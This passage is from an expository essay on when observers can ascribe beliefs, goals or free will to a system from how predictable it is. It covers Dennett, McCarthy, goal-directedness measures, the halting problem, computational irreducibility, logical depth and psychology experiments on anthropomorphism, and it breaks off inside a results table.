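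Dennett's two answers can be reconciled if we fix how much information and computation the predictor has. He says the lectern is not a believer because beliefs add nothing to what we can already predict about it, but beliefs also add nothing to what the Martian can already predict about us. For someone with one overheard phone call and a few seconds to think, attributing beliefs and desires greatly reduces the error in predictions about the car. It doesn't reduce the error for the lectern, because a rule that takes very little computation already predicts it perfectly. The Martian could check both facts. Dennett similarly wrote that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective matter.

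The reply works less well against someone who thinks that having a belief is an internal condition, like having a virus. That person can accept everything Dennett says about patterns and still ask what is going on in the broker's head.

Another difficulty is that people often predict each other by induction from past behaviour, without considering beliefs or desires. If a neighbour has walked his dog at seven every morning for a year, we expect him to do it tomorrow, just as we expect the tide to come in. On most mornings, attributing beliefs to him improves our predictions no more than attributing them to the lectern does. But if the dog falls ill, someone relying on induction would still predict a walk, whereas anyone who knows why the neighbour goes out would expect him to stay at home. A routine is therefore poor evidence for beliefs, and what people do when their circumstances change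 is better evidence.

### McCarthy on machines

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, similarly proposed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know little about.

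Even someone with the complete text of a programme may need to ascribe beliefs to it. The programme's current state is usually hidden, and a simulation of it and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations would establish certain general statements about its behaviour. McCarthy gave the example of a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If it won't run someone's programme, it may "believe" that the person has used up their quota, or that they don't want to run anything. A technician can often test these possibilities while knowing little about how the system works internally.

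This partly answers Minsky's remark that people who thoroughly understand a machine have no urge to attribute volition to it. McCarthy's technician might know the programme well and still talk about its beliefs, because that is the quickest way to find the fault.

McCarthy used the thermostat to show how simple an ascription of beliefs can be. In his simplest version, the thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. When his own house became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. The cause was instead a stuck valve, which prevented the controller from turning off the hot water. McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs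 to a thermostat helps only modestly, since we can understand it perfectly well without them.

He described all his reasons for ascribing beliefs as adaptations to limits on what we can know and calculate. But those limits alone can't make something a believer. We also know the state of a storm very incompletely, yet attributing desires to it doesn't improve our forecasts. We have evidence of beliefs when we know little about the mechanism but can still predict behaviour well by guessing at goals.

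### Predicting the result but not the moves

We can predict that a much stronger chess player will win even though we can't predict all their moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considered what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess that each will play the best move Yudkowsky himself can find, so his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better instead affects his forecast of the result, in which he gives more probability to final positions where Kasparov has won.

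His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Suppose the drive includes 12 junctions, each with three ways out, and he can only guess which one the friend will take. His error is 1.58 bits per junction, or 19 bits for the whole route, but he is almost certain of the destination. He would be just as certain if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the area. How hard the drive is to predict therefore depends on whether one is predicting the turns or the destination.

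However, something can take an unpredictable path to a predictable result without having a mind. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, a commenter pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. Another commenter made a similar objection to the original post, using the example of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom.

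A third commenter suggested what the difference might be. If we know the probability of every bounce, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without supposing that it is trying to. We can't do the same for Kasparov. Suppose Yudkowsky wrote down his probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves, and a machine chose its moves at random with those probabilities. If the probabilities were accurate, the machine's moves would be about as hard for him to predict as Kasparov's, but the machine would presumably lose to Mr G. Kasparov wins because he fits his moves to the position in ways that Yudkowsky can't see. Similarly, a driver who turned at random at each of the 12 junctions could take any of 531,441 routes, few of which would lead to the airport.

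Thermostats pass this test, unlike coins and pinballs. Another commenter noted that if he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Heating that switched on at random, for the same share of the time, would not keep the room at 20°C. The commenter saw nothing mysterious in this, because control systems vary their actions to keep some quantity near a target.

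### An animal in a maze

A small calculation shows how much evidence a successful goal-based prediction provides, and against which rival. Suppose that an experimenter places food at random in one of four arms of a maze, and that an animal goes to it in 9 of 10 trials. An observer who doesn't know where the food is can do no better than give each arm a probability of one quarter, so each choice carries 2 bits. A second observer knows where the food is and assumes that the animal heads for it with probability 0.9 and otherwise errs evenly among the other three arms. The second observer's average error per choice is

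0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30) ≈ 0.63 bits

The likelihood ratio of this model over chance, for all ten trials, is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1/3) ÷ 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 13,500

This slightly overstates the evidence for the goal model, because the observer chose 0.9 after seeing the results. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all possible error rates. Their method gives a ratio of about 3,200 here, which is still strong evidence that the animal isn't choosing at random.

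The goal model's predictive success is not evidence that the animal has any idea where the food is. If the only smell comes from the food, the simple rule "enter the arm that smells most strongly of food" predicts the same arm as the goal model in every trial. With the same error rate, it also leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty per choice. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore exactly 1, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't change it.

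Only trials for which the two models make different predictions can help us choose between them. The experimenter could let the animal watch the food go into an airtight jar in one arm, and then rub the food's scent on another. The goal model gives the arm with the jar a probability of 0.9, and the smell rule gives it 1/30. If the animal goes to the jar, the trial favours the goal model by 27 to 1. If it follows the scent, the trial favours the smell rule by the same amount. But a defender of the goal model could then say that the animal wanted the food and wrongly believed it was where the smell was. If we may always add a suitable false belief, no behaviour can count against the goal model.

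### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who largely agreed with Dennett, proposed a "unity condition" that limits such moves. Under this condition, explanations by wants and thoughts are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common (Bennett 1993, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*). For example, a predator may stalk, dig or lie in wait, prompted by a sound on one occasion and a movement on another. Each episode has its own chemical explanation, but probably no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get food" does cover them, and it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

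Bennett contrasted this with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so the behaviour does not justify attributing wants and thoughts to the creature. The same is true of an animal in the maze that finds food only by following a smell.

The condition has to allow for mistakes, because an animal that snaps at a fly-shaped piece of bark isn't in a situation where it can get food. Bennett therefore compared each situation with others that are similar for the animal and in which food is available. The animal counts as seeking food if its movement would probably have got food in those other situations. In the maze, we can then reasonably say that the animal had a false belief about the scented arm if it finds food in many other ways on other occasions. If it only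 ever follows the scent, the supposed belief explains nothing that the smell rule doesn't.

The condition also helps settle what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or may only want them to climb a tree. If it also calls when the right response to a leopard is something other than climbing, and its companions respond that way, the first interpretation has better support.

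Unlike McCarthy's justification, which depends mostly on our ignorance, Bennett's would still hold if we could explain each episode chemically. He accepted that such explanations would be deeper, and that we may one day have them, but separate chemical explanations would still not show what the episodes have in common. This is essentially Dennett's reply about the Martians, and Bennett complained that Dennett had never made it an official requirement, which would save him from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". A simple thermostat fails the requirement because it has only one kind of response, closing a switch, to one kind of stimulus, the temperature falling below a certain point.

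The unity condition is weaker than the necessity claim. Bennett concludes that if a simple rule covers everything an animal does, its behaviour doesn't support attributing thoughts to it. This doesn't prove that the animal has no thoughts, because we may have watched it in too few situations. The condition is also a matter of degree, because behaviour can be more or less varied.

### Measuring goal-directedness

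Researchers have turned these ideas into formulas. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between "agent" and "device" and calculate

P(agent | path) = M(agent) ÷ [M(agent) + M(device)]

M(agent) is the probability that agent models assign to the observed path, averaged over all such models, and M(device) is the same average for device models. The comparison is therefore of goals with simple rules rather than with chance.

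They also tested three paths that are harder to judge. In one, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. This path still favoured the agent models by nearly 100,000 to 1, because even a clumsy route to a distant balloon is unlikely to result from simple reactions. In another, the triangle followed the walls, and the device models had an error of 20.1, compared with 45.6 for the agent models (in natural-log units, as in the earlier table). The triangle's behaviour could be read as a desire to avoid walls, but the agent models could not represent that desire because they included only the four balloons as goals.

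In the third, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.3 |

The verdict changed from device to agent when the observer allowed that the agent might change goals. An observer who could switch the supposed goal freely at every step could fit many more paths, so the method treats switches as improbable, and each one adds to the error. Bennett's condition also discourages convenient changes of goal, but less formally.

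MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, took a different approach. They measured how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. The observer first specifies a utility function, which gives a number to how good each result is. The model of someone pursuing that goal is

π(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents competence. When β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. (If there are several choices in a row, the expected utility also takes account of later choices, which the model makes with the same competence.) This form assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

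MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of log π(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions)

summed over all the choices. In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 when it could go left or right. The best model also gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance. The score is therefore 0.19, while a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69. The animal in the four-arm maze would score about 0.95 per choice, which is the same thing as the reduction from 2 bits to 0.63.

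MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When the agent chose at random more often, its score fell. With random choices in 10 per cent of steps, it scored 2.4 for the environment's official goal, and with 50 per cent it scored 0.20. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured the best policy each time:

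| Squares in the goal | Score for the official goal | Score for the best goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed at it. This is roughly why the score for the official goal fell, although it rose slightly at the last step. The neural-network search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour gave high scores throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if its goal were to reach only those squares.

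The measure faces a version of the lectern problem, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its goal is simply to perform the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals in terms of results and leaving out actions. A system also scores zero for any result that it can't affect. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals, because the observer may have failed to include the result it was aiming at. The score applies only to the circumstances of the test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate its true goals from ones that merely happen to fit, as the scent and the jar do in the maze.

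### What the measures imply about thermostats

The two measures give different results for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues, who discuss the case without testing it, describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The general form of their method gives longer descriptions less initial probability, so neither description gains much of an advantage. On the other measure, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would score 0.69 per decision, which is the maximum for two options and the same score as the perfect mouse.

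The answers are compatible, because a thermostat's goal predicts its behaviour far better than chance but no better than a simple rule does. The same is true of an animal that follows its nose through the maze. A high MEG score therefore shows that behaviour is systematically related to a result, but it can't show that the unity condition holds.

Dennett thought a thermostat could gradually become a believer. A simple one has so few connections to the world that someone could attach the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and its "beliefs" would then be about water levels or speed. He imagined giving it an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Such a machine would need a complex internal organisation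 and would no longer work on a train. No short rule would cover everything it did, although "it keeps the room comfortable" would still predict a good deal of it. It would presumably also meet Bennett's condition.

A system whose behaviour is best predicted from a goal might still not deliberate. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a programme that plays the board game Go. Even without AlphaGo's usual search, the network plays at a high level by going directly from the position to a move. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. The goal is therefore the better description, even though the network's behaviour does not require it to represent possible moves and compare their outcomes. A programme that did compare them could play the same moves, so an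 observer who saw only the games would have the same evidence for its goal.

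## Mathematical limits on predicting an agent

An observer who learns more or calculates faster can usually predict a thing better. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that some agents would be unpredictable even to an observer who knew every relevant fact and law of nature. If this were true only of things with minds, it would distinguish them from the dice and random number generators that refute the criterion's strongest version.

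### Agents that do the opposite

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. One of his reasons was that a machine that writes down a description of its own state changes that state, so the description is always out of date. Takács notes that another reason came from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

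Ten years later, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about people. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain that she is about to order tea. If she came to believe this, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined. The scientist might find a prediction that would be true if she believed it, but it could be false if she didn't. MacKay concluded that she is not obliged to believe any prediction of her choice before she makes it, although a scientist who kept the predictions from her might be right every time.

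Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that a person could defeat even a scientist who keeps the prediction secret. He imagined a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She has all the information the predictor has about her, and time to work out what follows from it. If it implies that she will drive home by the coast road, she works this out and takes the hill road. The predictor's information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

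The predictor can't avoid being fooled by reversing the prediction at the last moment, because the agent would work out the reversal too. An onlooker who knows what the predictor expects can do better by expecting the agent to take the other road, unless she also wants to fool the onlooker. Scriven conceded that a person can fool at most one predictor fewer than the number of options, so with two roads she can't fool both the predictor and the onlooker.

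Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed the predictor and the driver could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the driver will do, including her calculations about him, and she has to work out what he will predict. Suppose each needs one step more than the other has. Then they can't both finish, however many steps each has. If she has 1,000 steps and he has 1,001, he finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns what to avoid. If she has 1,002, she finishes and he doesn't.

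Lewis and Richardson did not prove that the real requirements conflict in this way, but they saw no reason to think them compatible and treated Scriven's surprising conclusion as a reason to think they are not. A full simulation of the driver would include her simulation of the predictor, which would include his simulation of her, and so on, and this regress gives their view some support. Scriven needed a driver who could escape every possible predictor. If Lewis and Richardson are right, there is no such driver, because some possible predictor would succeed against any given driver, even though each predictor would fail against some possible driver.

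An agent that hears a prediction of its own behavior can defy it without calculating anything, and even a device with no mind can do this. For example, a box could have a lamp and a switch with positions marked "lit" and "dark". Anyone who wants to predict whether the lamp will be lit at noon sets the switch beforehand. At noon, a relay lights the lamp if the switch is at "dark" and leaves it off if the switch is at "lit". Every prediction made with the switch is therefore wrong, even if the predictor has unlimited computing power.

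Replacing the switch with a dial for probabilities shows how difficult the lamp is to predict. The lamp now does whichever has the lower probability on the dial, and stays dark if the dial is at one half. Someone who sets the dial to 60 per cent for "lit" gets darkness and an error of 1.32 bits. The best setting is one half, which gives an error of 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. But a bystander who reads the dial without setting it can predict the lamp with no error.

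The dial's setting and the lamp's response could both be fully determined, and a bystander could foresee both. The wiring only ensures that nobody can use the dial to announce a correct prediction with confidence. The bystander is therefore also a problem for Takács's argument that such paradoxes rule out any omniscient predictor and make determinism self-contradictory.

People have many ways to discover what others expect of them, whereas the lamp responds only to its dial. In one of Scriven's examples, a driver whose insurance agent refuses to cover him realises that the agent expects another accident, and takes more care. He might react in the same way to a friend's joke or a nervous passenger. A belief about what others expect would explain all these reactions together, which is the kind of evidence that Jonathan Bennett's unity condition requires.

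### The halting problem

In 1936, Turing used a similar reversal to prove a limit on what computer programmes can predict about one another. He showed, in effect, that no programme can tell in every case whether another programme will eventually stop or run forever. Watching the other programme isn't enough, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. In its usual modern form, the proof supposes that someone has written a programme, Forecast, that always gets the answer right, and then derives a contradiction:

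1. Write a second programme, Contrary, that takes the text of any programme and uses Forecast to find out whether that programme would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. Make Contrary loop forever if Forecast's answer is "stops", and stop if the answer is "runs forever".
3. Give Contrary its own text.
4. If Forecast's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. Forecast is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

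Contrary is a software version of the lamp. The proof shows that no single method can correctly predict, for every programme, whether it will stop, but it doesn't make any particular programme unpredictable. A given programme with a given input either stops or runs forever. If one trivial programme always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about that case, although we may not know which.

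The result also depends on unlimited memory. A machine with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever. The same check would work in principle on a real computer, but real computers have so many states that it would take too long.

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, applied the proof to agents. They replaced Forecast with an algorithm that predicts whether any agent will choose 0 or 1, and Contrary with an agent that does the opposite of the prediction. They concluded that free will needs an uncomputable, "extra-physical" component that no AI could simulate. But they started by assuming libertarian free will, which is incompatible with determinism. The contradiction arises with ordinary programmes alone, so it gives no reason to look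 outside physics. Their model also includes a saint who freely and predictably chooses the good every time.

### Lloyd's test

In *A Turing Test for Free Will*, Lloyd (2012) used these results to explain why people feel free. He considered "deciders", which take in a problem and either answer yes or no or never answer. His examples range from abstract machines to a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision. Lloyd then set a deadline after which no answer counts as "no". This makes every decision computable, but he showed that any general method for predicting the decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

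A small table of answers shows why:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A contrary decider would answer problem 1 with the opposite of decider 1's answer, problem 2 with the opposite of decider 2's, and so on. Its answers are no, yes, no, so it differs from every decider in the table at least once. In the full proof, the table contains every decider that meets the deadline, so the contrary decider cannot meet it. The contrary decider only predicts an answer and reverses it, so the prediction must take too long.

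Lloyd also makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof doesn't establish this for any particular decision, and one of his own anecdotes goes against it. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order, presumably without simulating his deliberation. Her success is compatible with the theorem because she was predicting only one man in one restaurant. The theorem also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a faster computer could still finish before the decider.

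Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a system asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, a system that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it has only two internal states, too few to model itself. A phone's operating system passes if someone adds memory whenever it needs more. It decides which programmes run, allocates memory to them and to itself, and has to run its algorithms to determine what it will decide.

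Lloyd notes that a very simple device could be wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. He regards this as cheating, but he intends the test for the system's own use, and an outsider who saw only the answers couldn't detect it. He also says that passing doesn't imply consciousness. It isn't clear that a phone believes anything about its own freedom, and the test can't determine whether it does.

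### Computational irreducibility

Lloyd's theorem covers all deciders together, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a property, computational irreducibility, that a single process can have. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result appreciably faster than by running it step by step. A planet's orbit is reducible, at least approximately, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a century without calculating its position on each day before then.

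Wolfram's examples are mostly cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. In the one he called Rule 30, the next colour of each cell depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule produces these rows:

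| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

The centre cells of the cellular automaton Rule 30 soon look random, and Wolfram's company has used them to generate pseudo-random numbers. The obvious way to find the centre cell at step 1,000 is to work through all the rows before it. Rule 90, which makes a cell black when exactly one of its neighbours is black, has a shortcut. Starting from a single black cell, every row whose number is a power of two has exactly two black cells, so we can describe row 1,048,576 without calculating any of the others. Rule 30 is conjectured to have no shortcut, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling how much work it takes to compute a distant centre cell.

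Rule 30 is a cellular automaton with a simple rule, a table of eight entries. Anyone who can see the present row can predict the next one exactly. Prediction is hard only for an observer who has to look far ahead with limited computing power. Nobody thinks the cells want anything, so computational irreducibility doesn't establish that a system has a mind.

Wolfram suspected that the brain's overall behaviour is computationally irreducible, and that this is why the will appears free. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), Krumm and Müller cite a reply by Selmer Bringsjord, who co-developed the Lovelace Test, that a will may appear free without being free. They accept the criticism and look for a property closer to actual freedom.

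### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller imagine a cook, John, who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. One night a machine scans him and his apartment, and a computer in a locked safe simulates what will happen. The computer correctly works out what he makes, but it might finish before he gets up or long after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller argue that when the computer finishes can't affect whether John chose freely.

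Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to include something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If a computer could find the answer by unrelated means, John might reasonably worry that his thoughts had nothing to do with it. But if every accurate predictor had to reproduce those thoughts, they would be the source of the choice even inside the safe. They call this property computational sourcehood.

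They conjecture that it is common. A universal machine is one that can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it. The conjecture is that every universal machine does this, for most of the machines it imitates, by some form of step-by-step simulation. They confirm this for a standard textbook design, in which one can easily read off each successive state of the imitated machine. They don't prove it in general, and several of their own constructions show how hard it is even to state properly:

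- Some machines waste effort. One might calculate an enormous prime number, discard it and print nothing. A universal machine can recognise this machine and print nothing straight away, so the conjecture has to allow exceptions.
- A clock that only counts steps can pass for a simulation of everything. If the method of reading its state may include a lot of calculation, the reader can take the number on the clock and run the imitated machine for that many steps. The reader is then doing all the work. Limiting the reader's time in proportion to the amount it has to read doesn't prevent this.
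- A universal machine could encrypt nearly all of the imitated machine's memory as it went along. It would be simulating step by step, but no simple method of reading could reveal this. Krumm and Müller argue for this case informally, and it rests on three assumptions that they state.

A definition that allows powerful readers therefore counts the clock as a simulation, while one that allows only simple readers excludes the encrypted machine. Krumm and Müller instead suggest requiring that similar states of the imitated machine correspond to similar states of the imitating machine. They show that one simple version of this requirement excludes the clock, but leave open how to define "similar" and whether the resulting conjecture is true.

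Proving the conjecture would not show that sourcehood belongs only to minds. The conjecture covers typical computations of every kind, so a payroll programme could be the source of its payslips in the same sense. To apply the idea to John, Krumm and Müller have to add that he consists of the relevant thoughts and emotions, which already assumes a mind. Sourcehood also concerns only exact reproduction, so a friend might guess John's breakfast correctly nine times in ten while knowing nothing about his grief.

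### Azadi's claim about autonomy

Azadi (2025) makes the much stronger claim in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that genuine autonomy implies undecidability. This means that for every autonomous system, there are questions about its future behaviour that no algorithm can answer in general. If this were true, anything whose entire future we could work out would lack autonomy, which is close to the necessity claim.

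Azadi defines an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, its internal logic helps determine what it does, and it can both read from and write to its environment. An ordinary thermostat that waits five minutes after each switch to protect the equipment meets all three conditions. At 18°C, it may turn on the heating or do nothing, depending on how long ago it last switched. It both reads and changes the room's temperature. One could exclude the thermostat by requiring the "novel behaviors" that Azadi mentions, but the definition includes no test of novelty.

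This thermostat meets the definition, yet every question about its behaviour is decidable. Suppose it registers whether the heating is on, how many whole minutes have passed since the last switch, from zero to five, and one of 41 temperatures. That makes 2 × 6 × 41 = 492 combinations. If each combination determines the next, the system starts repeating itself within 492 steps, and anyone who has watched for that long can say whether it will ever do a given thing.

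In the proof, Azadi first argues that an autonomous agent must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a universal machine can. Azadi chooses internal rules for the agent that copy those of a universal machine, and uses the environment as the machine's unlimited memory. This shows at most that some agents of the kind defined could be universal if they had unlimited external memory, not that all of them are. Azadi adds the condition that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, but this nearly assumes the conclusion, and no known animal or person meets it.

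The undecidability disappears if the notebook is finite, for the same reason as in the ten-bit machine. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have limited resources and leaves the consequences to future work. The paper also states that AI systems cannot have genuine autonomy, however complex they are. Yet a universal computer that reads and writes satisfies the paper's definition, and the proof depends on such a machine.

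There is a further problem with Definition 3, which is supposed to make computational irreducibility precise. It uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest programme that produces x when given y. A process P is irreducible, on this definition, if there is a constant c such that for almost all inputs i

K(P(i) | i) ≥ running time of P on i − c

But anyone with the input can obtain the output by running P. The shortest programme that does so is therefore never much longer than P itself, and for every input

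K(P(i) | i) ≤ length of P + a constant

Together, the two imply that the running time of P can't exceed the length of P plus some fixed number. If P is 1,000 bits long and the fixed number is 200, P must finish within 1,200 steps on almost every input. The definition therefore excludes the long computations it was meant to describe, such as a programme that runs Rule 30 for however many steps its input specifies, because the running time keeps growing with that number. It admits trivial programmes, such as one that copies the first digit of its input and stops.

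Azadi makes the same mistake in claiming that an irreducible deterministic system generates new information at a steady rate, so that the shortest description of its history grows in proportion to time. Someone who knows the rule and the starting state can reconstruct the whole history from the number of steps alone, though doing so may take a long time. For a million steps, the description needs only about 20 bits beyond the rule and the starting state.

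Another theorem in the paper is meant to derive irreducibility from undecidability. The proof considers starting states for which it is undecidable whether an event will happen. But this can't be undecidable for a single starting state, because either a programme that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be right about it. The proof also assumes that a shortcut would help to establish that an event will never happen, but a shortcut would only find the event sooner if it did happen. The paper doesn't establish that autonomous systems can't be predicted, though that may still be true.

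### Logical depth

Definition 3 wrongly compares the length of a programme with the time it takes to run. In 1988, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had proposed a measure that combines the two properly. The logical depth of a sequence is, roughly, the time that its shortest programme takes to produce it. The strict definition uses the fastest of the programmes that are nearly as short as the shortest, so that saving one or two bits can't change the answer drastically.

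| A million digits | Shortest kind of programme | Work it does | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | Little more than printing | Low |
| Rolls of a fair ten-sided die | A list of the digits | Little more than printing | Low |
| Digits of pi | A formula for pi | Arithmetic with very long numbers | Higher |

Logical depth is a better candidate for a mark of mind than randomness. A deep sequence has a short description that takes a lot of computation to unfold. Rolls of a fair ten-sided die have the largest possible prediction error for a ten-way choice, 3.32 bits per digit, but they are shallow because there is nothing to work out about them. A string of zeros is shallow because its order is trivial. Charles Bennett proved that a quick process is unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep. A deep object is therefore evidence of a long history of computation,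 and it is at least plausible that evolution, learning and careful thought produce such objects.

The digits of pi show why this still doesn't pick out minds. They look as random as rolls of a die to someone who doesn't recognise them, but a short programme can produce them all. The programme has no goals and compares no possible actions. Fast methods of calculating pi make its digits only moderately deep, but other mindless programmes can produce deeper output. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, its centre cells are an example, since the obvious method takes about a million cell updates to produce a thousand of them.

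An observer also can't tell from a sequence's depth where the calculation took place. A mathematician and a laptop might each calculate a million digits of pi, and a loudspeaker might play a recording of someone reading the same digits. The sequence and its depth are the same in all three cases, although the loudspeaker has calculated nothing. In practice, an observer could rarely measure the depth anyway. Finding the shortest programme for a sequence requires knowing which shorter candidates would eventually stop and print it, and no general method can determine that because the halting problem is undecidable.

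Deliberation can also leave a shallow record. For example, a commuter who compares the train with the bus every morning, and always takes the train, leaves a record that only repeats the word "train".

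## Experiments on how observers judge unpredictable behaviour

People who can't predict how something will behave rarely know whether it is random, broken or thinking. Psychologists have studied what they conclude, mostly by showing them gadgets, robots or moving shapes and asking how much of a mind each seems to have. On most views none of these objects has a mind, so we can learn from the experiments what leads people to attribute minds, but not which things have them.

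### The wish to understand and predict

Much of this research tests a theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It concerns anthropomorphism, which they define as attributing humanlike characteristics, and especially mental states, to things that aren't human. They proposed that three factors explain much of why people do this more in some cases than in others:

- *Elicited agent knowledge* is whatever the thing brings to mind about people. A robot with a face brings more to mind than a kettle does.
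- *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company. Chronically lonely people, for example, see their pets as more humanlike.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The psychologist Robert White introduced the term in 1959.

Effectance motivation is the factor that links mind attribution to predictive difficulty. People know a lot about how people work, at least from their own experience, and they can apply this knowledge to things they don't understand. For example, an office worker who doesn't know why the printer keeps stopping may decide that it dislikes large files, and so know to send smaller ones. The theory predicts that people will attribute more mind to a thing when it is harder to predict or when they have more reason to predict it, and that doing so will make them feel they understand it better.

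The theory is compatible with Dennett's view, though they seem to conflict. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if assuming that it does lets us predict its behaviour well. Epley and his co-authors claim that people try this assumption when their other predictions are failing. For example, someone who can't predict a die's rolls might reasonably try assuming that it has beliefs, then find that this doesn't improve their predictions.

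The early evidence for the theory was limited. In a 2008 study that Waytz and colleagues describe, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, and people with a strong desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were.

### Gadgets, robots and money for predictions

Waytz and colleagues then ran four experiments that varied predictability, or people's reasons for caring about it, while keeping the object the same. Participants rated how much each object had a mind of its own, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all". In all but the brain-scanning experiment, they also rated how much it had other mental properties, such as intentions, consciousness and emotions.

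| Experiment | People | Scale | Average rating | Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets | 32 | 1–7 | Unpredictable: 2.02 | Predictable: 1.69 | d = 1.03 |
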